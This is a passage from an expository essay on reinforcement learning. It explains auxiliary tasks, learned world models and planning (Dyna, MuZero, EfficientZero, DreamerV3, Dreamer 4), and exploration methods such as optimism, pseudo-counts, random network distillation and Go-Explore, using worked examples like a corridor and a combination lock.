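$$E = E_{\text{main}} + a\,E_{\text{pixels}} + b\,E_{\text{reward}} + c\,E_{\text{value}}$$

where $E_{\text{main}}$ comes from the actor-critic method, the other three terms come from pixel control, reward prediction and value replay, and the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each task counts. Only pixel control learns from something other than reward, since the other two tasks make further use of rewards that the agent has already received.

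Van Seijen and colleagues think that UNREAL helps when good features are hard to learn, as in navigating a 3D maze. They describe its reported gain on Atari games as minimal, and suggest that ordinary deep reinforcement learning already finds adequate features there. Lyle and colleagues also found that the effect of an extra prediction task depends on the game. An agent that also predicted randomly generated rewards had a higher feature rank and a better score on Montezuma's Revenge, but the extra task could slow learning in complex games with frequent rewards.

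*Stop Regressing* (2024) changes the form of the value target instead of adding another. A value network normally predicts a single number and is trained to minimise the squared error. *Stop Regressing* divides the range of possible values into bins and uses a classification loss to train the network to predict a probability for each bin. The paper reports significantly better performance in a variety of domains, and attributes most of the gain to coping better with noisy and changing targets. This makes sense, because under squared error a target that is wrong by 1,000 produces a gradient a thousand times as large as one that is wrong by 1, whereas a classification loss limits the gradient. Fixed bins also cap the estimates, so they can't grow forever as in the two-state example.

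Another approach is to learn about reaching states instead of collecting reward. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) worried that a few bits of reward can't train a large network. Their agents get no rewards or demonstrations during training and learn to reach any goal the researchers specify. The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, gives the critic a state, an action and several candidate future states. One candidate came later in the same run, and the critic learns to pick it out from the others, which come from different runs. The policy chooses actions that the critic associates with the goal.

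Every run supplies training examples for the critic, including runs that never reach the intended goal. Picking the right state from 256 candidates can provide up to 8 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit from a success or failure. The critic also learns from states that actually followed, so its targets don't shift with its own estimates, as bootstrapped targets do.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this richer signal could support deeper networks than the 2 to 5 layers usual in reinforcement learning. They measured how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. Compared with 4 layers, networks of up to 64 layers improved this score by 2 to 5 times on robotic manipulation, by more than 20 times in some long mazes and by more than 50 times on tasks with a simulated humanoid. On 8 of 10 tasks, the deeper networks beat every other method tested.

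Performance often jumped at a particular network depth. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one with a 16-layer network walked upright. With a 256-layer network, a humanoid learned to vault over a wall that had stopped one with 64 layers. Doubling the depth from 4 to 8 layers improved performance more than increasing the width of a 4-layer network from 256 to 2,048 units.

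These gains are large, although a score can rise fiftyfold mainly because it started close to zero. They don't show that the method needs little experience, because Wang and colleagues relied on fast simulators to supply more data. The method also requires somebody to specify a goal state, and for a task like building a profitable company, deciding which states count as success is a large part of the problem.

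### Where good generalisation comes from

Silver and colleagues argue that an agent in a rich environment must generalise to collect reward efficiently. Their argument doesn't explain how the agent would learn to generalise, and Sutton, a co-author, acknowledged to Patel in 2025 that the field has no good method for this.

Sutton's explanation was that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, searches only for a solution to the problems the network was trained on. If several solutions fit, nothing in the procedure favours the one that will work best on new states. He pointed out that training a network on something new often ruins what it had learned before, which is a harmful kind of generalisation. He added that researchers have very few automatic techniques for promoting transfer and that modern deep learning uses none of them. This seems too strong, because auxiliary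 tasks can improve the features that states share, but nobody has shown that they do so reliably.

These successes involve a lot of human choice. Wang and colleagues needed layer normalisation and shortcut connections between layers to train their deep networks, and the depth at which performance jumped varied from 8 layers on one task to 64 on another. In the fruit-collecting task, van Seijen and colleagues worked out for themselves which states should share a value. They split the reward into ten parts, one for each possible fruit location, and had the network learn a separate value function for each part. Each function depends mainly on where the agent is, so there are only about 1,000 values to learn instead of more than 60,000. The agent learned much faster than DQN with an identical network, and faster still when the researchers removed the inputs that didn't matter to each function.

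## Learning a model of the environment and planning with it

Sutton told Patel, "We don't just learn from the reward," in reply to the worry that reward is too small. To explain where the rest of the learning goes, he described his standard picture of an agent, which has a policy, a value function, a way of turning raw sensations into a state, and a transition model. The transition model holds the agent's beliefs about what its actions will lead to. These beliefs can be about physics or about something as abstract as how to travel from California to Edmonton for an interview.

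"Transition model" is another name for an environment model. Every step helps train it, including the steps in the five-room corridor that earn no reward. Silver and colleagues count such a model as knowledge because their definition of knowledge covers any information inside the agent, including what it uses to predict features of future observations.

To decide which way to go, the agent has to combine its knowledge of how the rooms connect with the reward. Sutton's Dyna design from 1991 is a simple way to do this.

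### Imagined steps in the corridor

A Dyna agent repeats three operations:

1. It takes a real step and updates its value estimate for that action, for example by Q-learning.
2. It records the result in its environment model, such as "right from room 3 leads to room 4, with a reward of 0".
3. It picks some actions that it has tried before, looks up their results in the model, and makes the same update for each as if it had just taken them.

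Suppose the agent leaves the corridor on the fourteenth step of its first run, having tried both actions in every room. All its estimates start at 0, the discount rate is 0.9, and the step size is 1, which is safe here because the environment is deterministic.

During the first 13 steps, the imagined steps change nothing, because every reward in the model is 0 and so is every value. Leaving through the exit then raises the value of going right from room 5 to 1. Q-learning alone would learn nothing else from this run, and it would need four more runs to carry the reward back to room 1. A Dyna agent can do it at once. It imagines going right from room 4, finds that this leads to room 5, and gives that action a value of 0.9 × 1. An imagined step right from room 3 then gets 0.9 × 0.9, and so on. Once the updates settle, the agent has a value for every action:

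| Value after planning | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Go left | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Going right is better in every room, so the agent walks straight out on its second run. If it picks imagined steps at random from the ten in its model, it needs 40 on average for the reward to reach room 1, but only four if it works backwards from the exit. In the fifty-room corridor, working backwards would take 49 imagined steps, while Q-learning without a model would need 49 more runs.

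The imagined steps contain no new information about the corridor. They combine one reward with ten observed transitions, using computation instead of more experience. Until the agent finds the exit and gets that reward, every value stays at 0 no matter how many steps it imagines.

### How much a model can save

In the corridor, a model saves a few runs, but in some problems it saves far more. In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (2019), Wen Sun, Nan Jiang and colleagues constructed a family of problems and proved that a model-based learner needs a number of runs that grows polynomially with the horizon, while every model-free learner needs exponentially many. They counted an algorithm as model-free if it uses observations only through the values that its candidate value functions assign to them, which covers Q-learning and similar methods.

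A puzzle with twenty switches shows how this can happen. The agent sets each switch up or down, one at a time. After the last one, twenty lamps indicate which switches are in the right position. The reward is 1 if every lamp is lit and 0 otherwise, and the agent knows this rule.

A model-free learner gets no help from the lamps. Three lit lamps and nineteen lit lamps both earn a reward of 0, so all its candidate value functions treat the two results alike. It can rule out only one of the 1,048,576 combinations per run, so it needs about half a million runs on average. A learner that models the lamps gets 20 bits of information from its first run, even though that run almost certainly earns no reward. It can then work out the right position of every switch and collect the reward on the second run.

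The model-based learner also needs to know that each lamp depends only on its own switch. If any lamp could depend on any combination of switches, one run would reveal very little. Sun and colleagues likewise assume that the learner starts with a set of candidate models that includes the true one. They show that a large advantage is possible, but not how often real environments have this structure.

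### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero plans with a learned model, but it trains the model in a way that would ignore the lamps. AlphaZero had looked ahead in Go, chess and shogi by using the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, wanted an agent that could look ahead without knowing the rules, so that it could also play Atari games. MuZero consists of three functions, all neural networks:

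- The *representation function* $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state, $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$, which is a large array of numbers.
- The *dynamics function* $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state, $(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The *prediction function* $f$ takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value, $(p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$.

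Before each move, MuZero uses these functions to search a tree of possible futures. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts at the present position and goes down the tree, choosing at every point the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have already taken action $a$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P(a)$ is the probability that the policy gives to $a$, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the total for all actions at that point, and $c$ is about 1.25. The second term favours actions to which the policy gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a point outside the tree, the dynamics function predicts the new hidden state and the prediction function estimates its value.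 The search then uses that estimate and any rewards predicted on the way to update the average for every action on the path. Simulations don't have to reach the end of the game, because the search bootstraps from the value function's estimate of the return after the last step.

For example, suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, but simulations through A have an average value of 0.4 and those through B average 0.7. After 50 simulations, the search has tried B 31 times and A 19 times. MuZero picks its move in proportion to these counts and trains its policy to match them, so the policy's target for B rises from 0.2 to 0.62. This correction is available immediately, whether or not the move earned a reward. Like Dyna's imagined steps, it comes from computation on what the agent has already learned.

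To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, starts from the first observation, and applies the dynamics function to the next five actions actually taken. At each step it compares three predictions with their targets:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\big[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\,\big]$$

The reward target, $u$, is the reward the agent received, and the policy target, $\pi$, comes from the search counts. The value target, $z$, is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the discounted sum of ten actual rewards and the search's value estimate after them. The board-game version therefore doesn't bootstrap its value targets from estimates at later positions. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaZero the same way, so Sutton seems to have misspoken when he told Patel that it used TD learning.

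The loss does not require the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed it this way so that the model would not have to track details that don't affect play. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without being given the rules of any of them. In Atari, it outscored the best earlier agent, which had no model, on 42 of 57 games.

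Further experiments tested how much planning contributed. On Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same size by Q-learning without search, and it learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. They suggest that search provides a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's biased and noisy targets. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again with the latest network, which gives fresh targets without new experience. With 200 million frames per game, its median score was 731% of the human score, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent trained on the same number of frames.

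Longer searches helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero played better as its search time increased to ten seconds per move, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second. In Atari, the gains were small and stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

MuZero scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two games in which rewards are very rare. Two agents without a model scored between 2,000 and 2,500 on Montezuma's Revenge. MuZero may have explored badly, but its loss function would also have made the problem worse. Until the agent finds a reward, the reward and value targets are all zero, and searching among futures that are all predicted to have no value gives the policy almost nothing to learn. The agent could pass through many rooms without the loss training its model to represent them.

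DeepMind trained MuZero separately for each game, which fits Ord's suspicion that a shortage of information limits the range of what an agent learns. When Patel raised this, Sutton answered that the designers had never aimed to build one agent for all the games. He said the general idea has no such limit, since chess and Atari would be different states in a single world, as they are for a person.

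### Adding a loss for what the agent sees

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that MuZero's three targets don't provide enough signal to learn a model from little experience. The reward is a single number, often zero, the value targets are noisy because of bootstrapping, and the policy targets come from a search that depends on the model. Their agent, EfficientZero, adds a fourth target based on the observations.

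After each action, the dynamics function predicts the next hidden state. The representation function then turns the actual next screen into a hidden state, and EfficientZero trains the prediction to match it, using what Ye and colleagues call a consistency loss. The agent gets a target like this on every step, and each target has at least a few hundred dimensions, compared with one for the reward.

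The network could minimize such a loss by giving every screen the same hidden state. To prevent this, EfficientZero uses a method called SimSiam, which holds the target fixed and adjusts only the prediction, with a small extra network on the prediction's side. In practice, this usually keeps the features from collapsing.

EfficientZero also makes two smaller changes. It predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward on each one, and it uses the model to correct value targets that come from old data. Ye and colleagues tested all three changes on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of experience per game, or about two hours of play. They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1, and then removed one change at a time:

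| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Without predicting total reward | 1.48 | 0.55 |
| Without corrected value targets | 1.47 | 0.84 |
| MuZero | 0.56 | 0.23 |

This is a fairly direct test of where the learning signal comes from, because the agents had the same number of steps and the same reward function. Removing the consistency loss reduced the mean score by more than half and the median by about two thirds. The median is more reliable here because EfficientZero scored 14 times the human level on Breakout, which alone adds 0.55 to its mean.

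Ye and colleagues examined the effect of the consistency loss by freezing the trained networks and training a decoder to turn their hidden states back into images. The decoder could reconstruct the current screen with or without the loss, but it could reconstruct predicted future screens only when the networks had been trained with it. Without the loss, the dynamics function had not learned to produce states that resembled the ones the agent would reach.

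The gain may not come entirely from better planning. The SPR agent adds a similar loss to Rainbow, which has no search, and uses it only to learn better features. Its median score was 0.42, against 0.27 for DrQ, a model-free agent with image augmentation but no such loss. Predicting observations therefore seems to help even an agent that never plans, much as auxiliary tasks do. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) supports this finding with another world model, where removing the loss that ties one moment's features to the next significantly reduced scores on most of five Atari games.

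The consistency loss helps little when an agent can't find the reward. On Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, EfficientZero scored 97, while the human tester scored 69,571 and random play scored 25.

### Dreamer and the Minecraft diamond

The Dreamer agents also predict the observations themselves. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its environment model, or "world model", compresses each observation into a short code and predicts the next code from the past codes and actions. It also uses the same internal state to predict the reward and whether the run will continue, and to reconstruct the observation.

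DreamerV3 then learns to act much as Dyna does, except that it trains on whole imagined sequences. Each sequence starts from a moment in stored experience and runs for about 15 steps, with the actor choosing actions and the world model predicting the consequences. The critic estimates the reward still to come after the last imagined step. DreamerV3 combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates, using a weighting like that of TD(λ), and trains both the actor and the critic on the result. In the real environment, it follows the actor without any search.

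Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the preprint of the same work, tested which signal matters most to the world model. They compared the full agent on 14 tasks with two altered versions. One version stopped errors in predicting reward and value from shaping the model's internal features, and the other did the same for errors in reconstructing the observations. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. The actor still learned to maximise reward in both versions, so the experiment separates reward as the agent's objective from reward as the only signal that teaches it to represent the world.

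DreamerV3 is best known for being the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a curriculum. Each run takes place in a new, randomly generated world and lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a series of tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground. On each step, the agent gets an image of 12,288 numbers, its inventory and health, and usually a reward of 0.

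The task is less sparse than it sounds, because the diamond isn't the only thing that earns a reward. The agent gets +1 the first time in each run that it obtains any of 12 items:

- a log, a plank, a stick and a crafting table
- a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone and a stone pickaxe
- iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot and an iron pickaxe
- a diamond

The agent also gains or loses 0.01 reward for each heart of health. The milestones mark out a route for the agent, and the designers had to know that route to choose them. Each milestone gives a reward only once per run, so the agent can't keep collecting reward by gathering wood.

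With its settings, DreamerV3 probably needed the milestones. Its discount rate of 0.997 per step makes rewards lose most of their weight after about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to get a diamond. At the start of a run, a reward that far away would be discounted to less than $10^{-31}$ of its original value, indistinguishable from zero for any critic. With milestones, the agent only has to look ahead to the next item. A discount rate closer to 1 would preserve the distant reward but make the values harder to learn.

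All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Three strong model-free agents that Hafner and colleagues tuned or trained for comparison found none, although some got as far as the iron pickaxe. At the end of training, DreamerV3 collected a diamond in only 0.4% of runs. It earned an average total reward of 9.1 per run, compared with 7.1 for the best of the others, so it reached about two more milestones on average.

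Scientific American (2025) reports Hafner as saying that Dreamer needs about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, whereas expert players need 20 to 30 minutes. The full training also took nine days on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running at once. At 20 steps per second, the 100 million steps come to about 58 days of play, so the gap in experience is probably larger than it appears from the nine-day figure. The 20 to 30 minutes also exclude the expert players' many hours of earlier practice.

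Larger versions of DreamerV3 scored higher and needed less experience to learn a task, and so did versions that made more updates per step. Both changes use extra computation to learn more from the same observations. On Montezuma's Revenge, DreamerV3 scored 1,852 after 200 million frames, while MuZero scored 0 after the same number. PPO scored 2,368 without any world model, so DreamerV3's lead over MuZero may not come from what it learns from observations.

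### Learning from recordings alone

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed the interaction with the game altogether. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned to get diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recorded play. It sees only the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, and a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions. They trained it in three phases:

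1. The world model learned to predict video of the game. Most of the video can lack any record of the player's actions, because a small amount with actions was enough to teach the model what each action does.
2. The agent learned to copy the actions in the recordings for each of several tasks, and to predict the rewards in them.
3. The agent practised inside the world model by reinforcement learning. It trained a value function by TD learning and made actions that turned out better than expected more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the policy it had copied.

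A world model can mislead an agent if it receives the agent's task as input. The recordings for a given task tend to show people succeeding at it, so a model given the task of collecting a diamond could learn that diamonds appear when the task calls for one, whatever the agent does. Dreamer 4 therefore hides the task from the part of the network that predicts the future, so that only the agent's actions can affect what happens next.

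Dreamer 4 supports Sutton's claim that an agent can learn most of what it knows from data other than reward. It is weaker evidence about whether an agent can learn from sparse reward by itself. The recordings already showed how to reach the later milestones, so the agent did not have to discover them. It also started by imitating people, which Sutton considers a small addition to trial and error.

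### What can go wrong with a model

Small errors in a model build up over a long prediction. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it gets 15 steps in a row right 86% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. This is why DreamerV3 predicts only about 15 steps ahead and uses the critic to estimate the reward after that. Bootstrapping from the critic removes the need to predict thousands of steps, while the few steps of reward predicted by the model make the agent less dependent on the critic.

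Agents can also reduce the harm from model errors by having the model predict less detail. Ye and colleagues give the example of a Pong player who stands still while the ball approaches. It is easy to predict that the player will lose a point, but hard to predict on exactly which frame. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over several steps, which doesn't require knowing the exact frame. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to past frames during training and prediction, so that the model learns to tolerate errors in its own output.

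Planning can make a model's errors worse because it looks for the best outcome, and some of the best outcomes in an inaccurate model are mistakes. Suppose a Dyna agent's model wrongly records that going left from room 1 leads out of the corridor with a reward of 1. Planning would raise the value of going left from room 2 to 0.9, above the 0.73 for going right, and the agent would head for the wall. If it can still act in the environment, it will hit the wall and correct the model. Dreamer 4 learns only from recordings and can't correct its model this way, so its penalty for straying from human behaviour is a sensible precaution.

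Another limitation of MuZero is that its dynamics function predicts a single next state, so it can't separately represent the possible outcomes of a chance event, such as a dice roll. Schrittwieser and colleagues left this for later work.

A model that predicts observations may also spend much of its capacity on irrelevant details, a criticism Schrittwieser and colleagues made of models that reconstruct the screen. It can also miss something small but important. In Breakout, a ball one pixel wide makes up about 0.02% of a 64 by 64 pixel image, so a model could leave out the ball and still reconstruct almost everything, but it would be useless for playing the game.

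Reconstruction was DreamerV3's most important signal, which seems to contradict Schrittwieser and colleagues. The amount of experience may explain part of the difference. MuZero's main Atari agents had 20 billion frames per game, which provide plenty of rewards even if each carries little information. EfficientZero had 400,000 frames, and the same three targets were not enough. Its consistency loss is a compromise because it predicts learned features of the next screen instead of pixels, and these features can leave out some of the irrelevant detail. LeCun recommends abstract prediction for the same reason.

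### Replay as a rival to the model

An agent may not need a learned model to get these benefits. In the corridor, the Dyna agent's model is a table of ten transitions. An agent that stored its 14 steps and replayed them could make the same updates. A neural network trained on those steps could at best reproduce them and might introduce errors.

Hado van Hasselt, Matteo Hessel and John Aslanides made this argument in 2019, in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* They expected replay to match or beat a learned model if the agent uses the model only to generate extra steps from states it has already visited and then learns from those steps by an ordinary model-free method. They could test this against SimPLe, a recent agent that learned to predict Atari video and trained its policy on its predictions, with strong results from only 400,000 frames per game. Ye and colleagues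 report that Rainbow could achieve comparable results without a model once researchers had tuned it for small amounts of data. In Ye and colleagues' own comparison, another group's tuned Rainbow had a lower mean score than SimPLe (0.26 against 0.44) but a higher median (0.20 against 0.14).

A learned model has to provide something that stored steps can't. It can predict what the current policy would do, which a stored sequence from an older policy doesn't show. DreamerV3, for example, can start from a moment in that sequence and let its current actor choose every action. A model can also be used to consider actions that the agent has never taken in a given state, as MuZero does whenever it searches. Both uses depend on the model generalising correctly beyond the recorded experience, so learning a model raises the same problem of generalisation as learning a value function.

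EfficientZero reached a median of 1.09, more than five times the tuned Rainbow's, from the same number of steps. This suggests that learned models had overtaken replay by 2021, at least in games with fairly frequent rewards. SPR reached a median of 0.42 without any search, so some of that improvement probably came from learning to predict observations rather than from planning with the predictions.

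## Finding the first reward, and what theory guarantees

Until an agent has found a reward, bootstrapping gives it nothing to learn from. If all its value estimates start at 0, a step without reward has a TD error of $0 + \gamma \cdot 0 - 0 = 0$. Replaying the step or planning with an environment model gives the same error of 0. An actor-critic agent multiplies its policy update by the TD error, so its policy doesn't change either. The agent keeps acting as it did at the start, usually at random, until it happens to reach a reward.

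### A lock with twenty positions

A version of Park and colleagues' combination lock with a single reward at the end shows how long it can take to find the first reward. The lock has 20 positions. At each one, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to position 1, and the action that moves it forward varies from position to position. Opening the lock earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0.

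An agent that acts at random gets 20 steps right in a row about once in a million attempts. Most attempts end after a step or two, so the agent needs about 2.1 million steps on average to open the lock for the first time.

Suppose the agent then learns by Q-learning with a step size of 1, and acts at random wherever its estimates are equal. The first success gives a value only to the right action in position 20. Position 19 gets a value only after the agent reaches position 20 by chance again, which takes about another million steps. Reaching position 19 takes half as many, and so on. The total is about 4.2 million steps. Perfect credit assignment would pass the reward back to position 1 immediately, but it would save only the second half of those steps.

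### Optimism as a signal

An agent can escape this problem by starting with estimates that are too high. Suppose every action in the lock starts with a value of 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a step size of 1. The agent tries the wrong action in position 1 and gets no reward. The TD error is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 1 = -0.1$, so that action's estimate falls to 0.9. The right action gets no reward either, and its estimate falls to the same value.

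The values of the two actions diverge when the agent tries them again. The wrong action leads back to position 1, where the best estimate is now 0.9, so that action's value drops to 0.81. The right action stays at 0.9 as long as position 2 has an untried action. The agent therefore learns to move forward before it has received any reward. Bootstrapping works as it did in the corridor, except that it passes back the assumed value of untried actions.

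One-step updates spread this optimism slowly, but an agent with an environment model can use it right away. The agent assumes that any untried action earns the full reward, and plans a route to the nearest untried action. It opens the 20-position lock in at most 230 steps. Every trip from position 1 ends either with a wrong action or with the lock open. A trip that ends with the wrong action in position $k$ takes $k$ steps, and the agent makes at most one such trip for each position. Those trips take at most 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps, and the successful one takes 20.

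| Positions in the lock | Random play, average steps to first reward | Optimistic planning, maximum steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 20 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 65 |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 230 |
| 50 | 2.3 quadrillion | 1,325 |

One try per action is enough here because the lock is deterministic. When chance plays a part, the agent has to try each action several times, and its optimism should fade gradually. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a standard way to do this, which adds a bonus to the Bellman equation:

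$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\hat R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}\Big]$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average reward so far, $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. After 100 tries the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one. If it shrank as fast as $1/N$, the agent would explore too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour, as Kolter and Ng proved in 2009.

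In a video game, the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so the counts would almost all be 0. Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with *pseudo-counts*. They trained a model to estimate how probable each screen is, and measured how much that estimate rises when the agent sees the screen once more. If the probability is $\rho$ before and $\rho'$ after, the pseudo-count is

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

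Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 2%. If one more viewing raises this to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the model has almost nothing left to learn from that screen.

Bellemare and colleagues also tried starting a neural network's value estimates high. This helped in Freeway but made little difference in the other four hard Atari games they tested. The likely reason is that the network generalises, so when it lowers its estimates for familiar screens, it also lowers them for screens the agent has never seen, and the optimism disappears before the agent can act on it.

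### Passing uncertainty back

Another approach is to have the agent keep track of what it doesn't know. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer show in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that several popular methods lose this information when they bootstrap. Suppose state A leads to state B without reward, and the agent thinks B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Without discounting, these methods would train A's value to 0.5 with no uncertainty. The agent would then choose a state it knows is worth 0.6 over A, and never find out what B is worth.

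Their method trains several networks in parallel, each bootstrapping from its own estimates. Each network gives A the same value as B, so if one values B at 1 and another values it at 0, their estimates of A differ by just as much. At the start of each run, the agent picks one network at random and follows it throughout.

Relying on the networks to disagree isn't enough when there has been no reward, because they may all learn to predict 0 everywhere. Osband and colleagues therefore add a fixed random function to each network's output, called a *prior function*, and train the rest of the network so that the sum fits the data. The networks' predictions become similar for states the agent has visited often. In other states the random functions keep the predictions different, and some network will probably give an unvisited state a high value.

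Following one network for a whole run is important because the agent can head straight for an unexplored position that the network overvalues. If the agent chose randomly on every step, it would have to be lucky 20 times in a row to open the lock.

Osband and colleagues tested this on an $N \times N$ grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, drops one row per step, and moves left or right. It gets a reward of 1 only if it moves right every time. Each move to the right also carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, so an agent that hasn't found the reward has a reason to stop looking. Without this kind of exploration, learning takes at least about $2^N$ runs. With prior functions, the time grew roughly as $N^3$ on grids of up to 60 rows. For $N = 60$, $2^N$ is more than $10^{18}$ and $N^3$ is 216,000. Methods based on counting visits did much worse, even with exact counts.

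Like the random targets in InFeR, prior functions contain no information about the environment, but they encourage the agent to explore and collect it.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge has been the standard test of exploration for a decade. To earn the first reward, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, and climb a third ladder to a key (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). The key is in the first of 24 rooms in the first level. DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), agents without a bonus for novelty scored at most 2,500, even with up to 22 billion frames.

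Failure to find reward does not fully explain these scores. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, note that an agent acting at random picks up the key once every few hundred thousand steps. DQN's 200 million frames are 50 million steps, enough for random play to find the key around a hundred times. DQN acts at random only part of the time, but it probably found the key at least occasionally and failed to learn from the reward. That would fit Lyle and colleagues' finding that better features alone could raise scores on this game.

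Novelty bonuses helped a great deal. With bonuses based on pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run was consistently scoring 6,600 by 100 million frames.

Burda and colleagues used a simpler measure of novelty, *random network distillation* (RND). One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict the first network's output for each screen the agent sees. The second network's error is small on familiar screens and large on new ones, so it can serve as the bonus.

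A bonus for errors in predicting what happens next can trap the agent. An agent in front of a television showing static could never predict the next image, so it would keep earning the bonus by watching. Burda and colleagues saw something similar in the game when they used *sticky actions*, which randomly repeat the previous action to stop agents from memorising a sequence. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen went back and forth between two rooms, because it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary, and it scored 400. RND avoids this because its fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen.

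RND scored 8,152 on average after about 2 billion frames, or more than a year of continuous play. PPO without a bonus scored 2,497, and the average human scored 4,753. In a separate experiment without any reward from the game, agents following the RND bonus found more than half of the first level's rooms.

RND was much weaker at plans that span many rooms. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door once, and the last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors closed, even though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, so their agent rarely finished the level.

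Comparisons between bonuses can mislead because researchers test them on different agents. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow. All of them consistently reached about 2,500 points. The older pseudo-counts did as well as the newer bonuses, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames. However, the paper's version of RND kept the bonus but left out other parts of the original method.

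*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases this kind of bonus on improvement in the agent's predictions instead of on prediction errors, so the agent gets no bonus for watching static, which never becomes more predictable. The paper reports non-trivial scores on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

### Going back before exploring

Much higher scores came from a method that doesn't use a novelty bonus to train a policy. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that earlier agents fail for two reasons. They lose track of promising places they have visited, and the random actions they take on the way stop them from getting back. Their method, Go-Explore, first builds up an archive of places by repeating four operations:

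1. It picks a saved state from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. It restores the game to exactly that state.
3. It takes random actions from there.
4. It saves any new kind of screen it reaches, along with the actions that led there. Screens count as the same kind if they look alike after heavy shrinking.

The lock shows why this works so well. Suppose the archive holds the first $k$ positions, and the agent restores one at random and takes one random action. It reaches a new position with probability $1/(2k)$, so finding one takes $2k$ tries on average. Opening the lock then takes 2 + 4 + … + 40 = 420 steps on average, compared with 2.1 million for random play from the start. The agent still acts at random and needs no value function.

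This phase produces a list of actions, not a policy that can handle randomness, so Go-Explore trains a policy in a second phase. Training starts near the end of a successful recorded run, and the starting point gradually moves back, as in the curriculum for the fifty-room corridor. On Montezuma's Revenge, the first phase reached 24,758 points, and the trained policy scored 43,791 with sticky actions.

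Go-Explore had the advantages over DQN and RND that it could restore any saved state of the game and that it explored a version without sticky actions. In another experiment, Ecoffet and colleagues also gave it the player's room, coordinates, level and keys. With this information, the trained policy averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human record of 1.2 million.

A simulated robot task gives better evidence that returning to saved states made the difference. A robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door, and received a reward only for success. Go-Explore reliably found solutions, but an agent with a count-based bonus and the same description of the robot's situation found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore.

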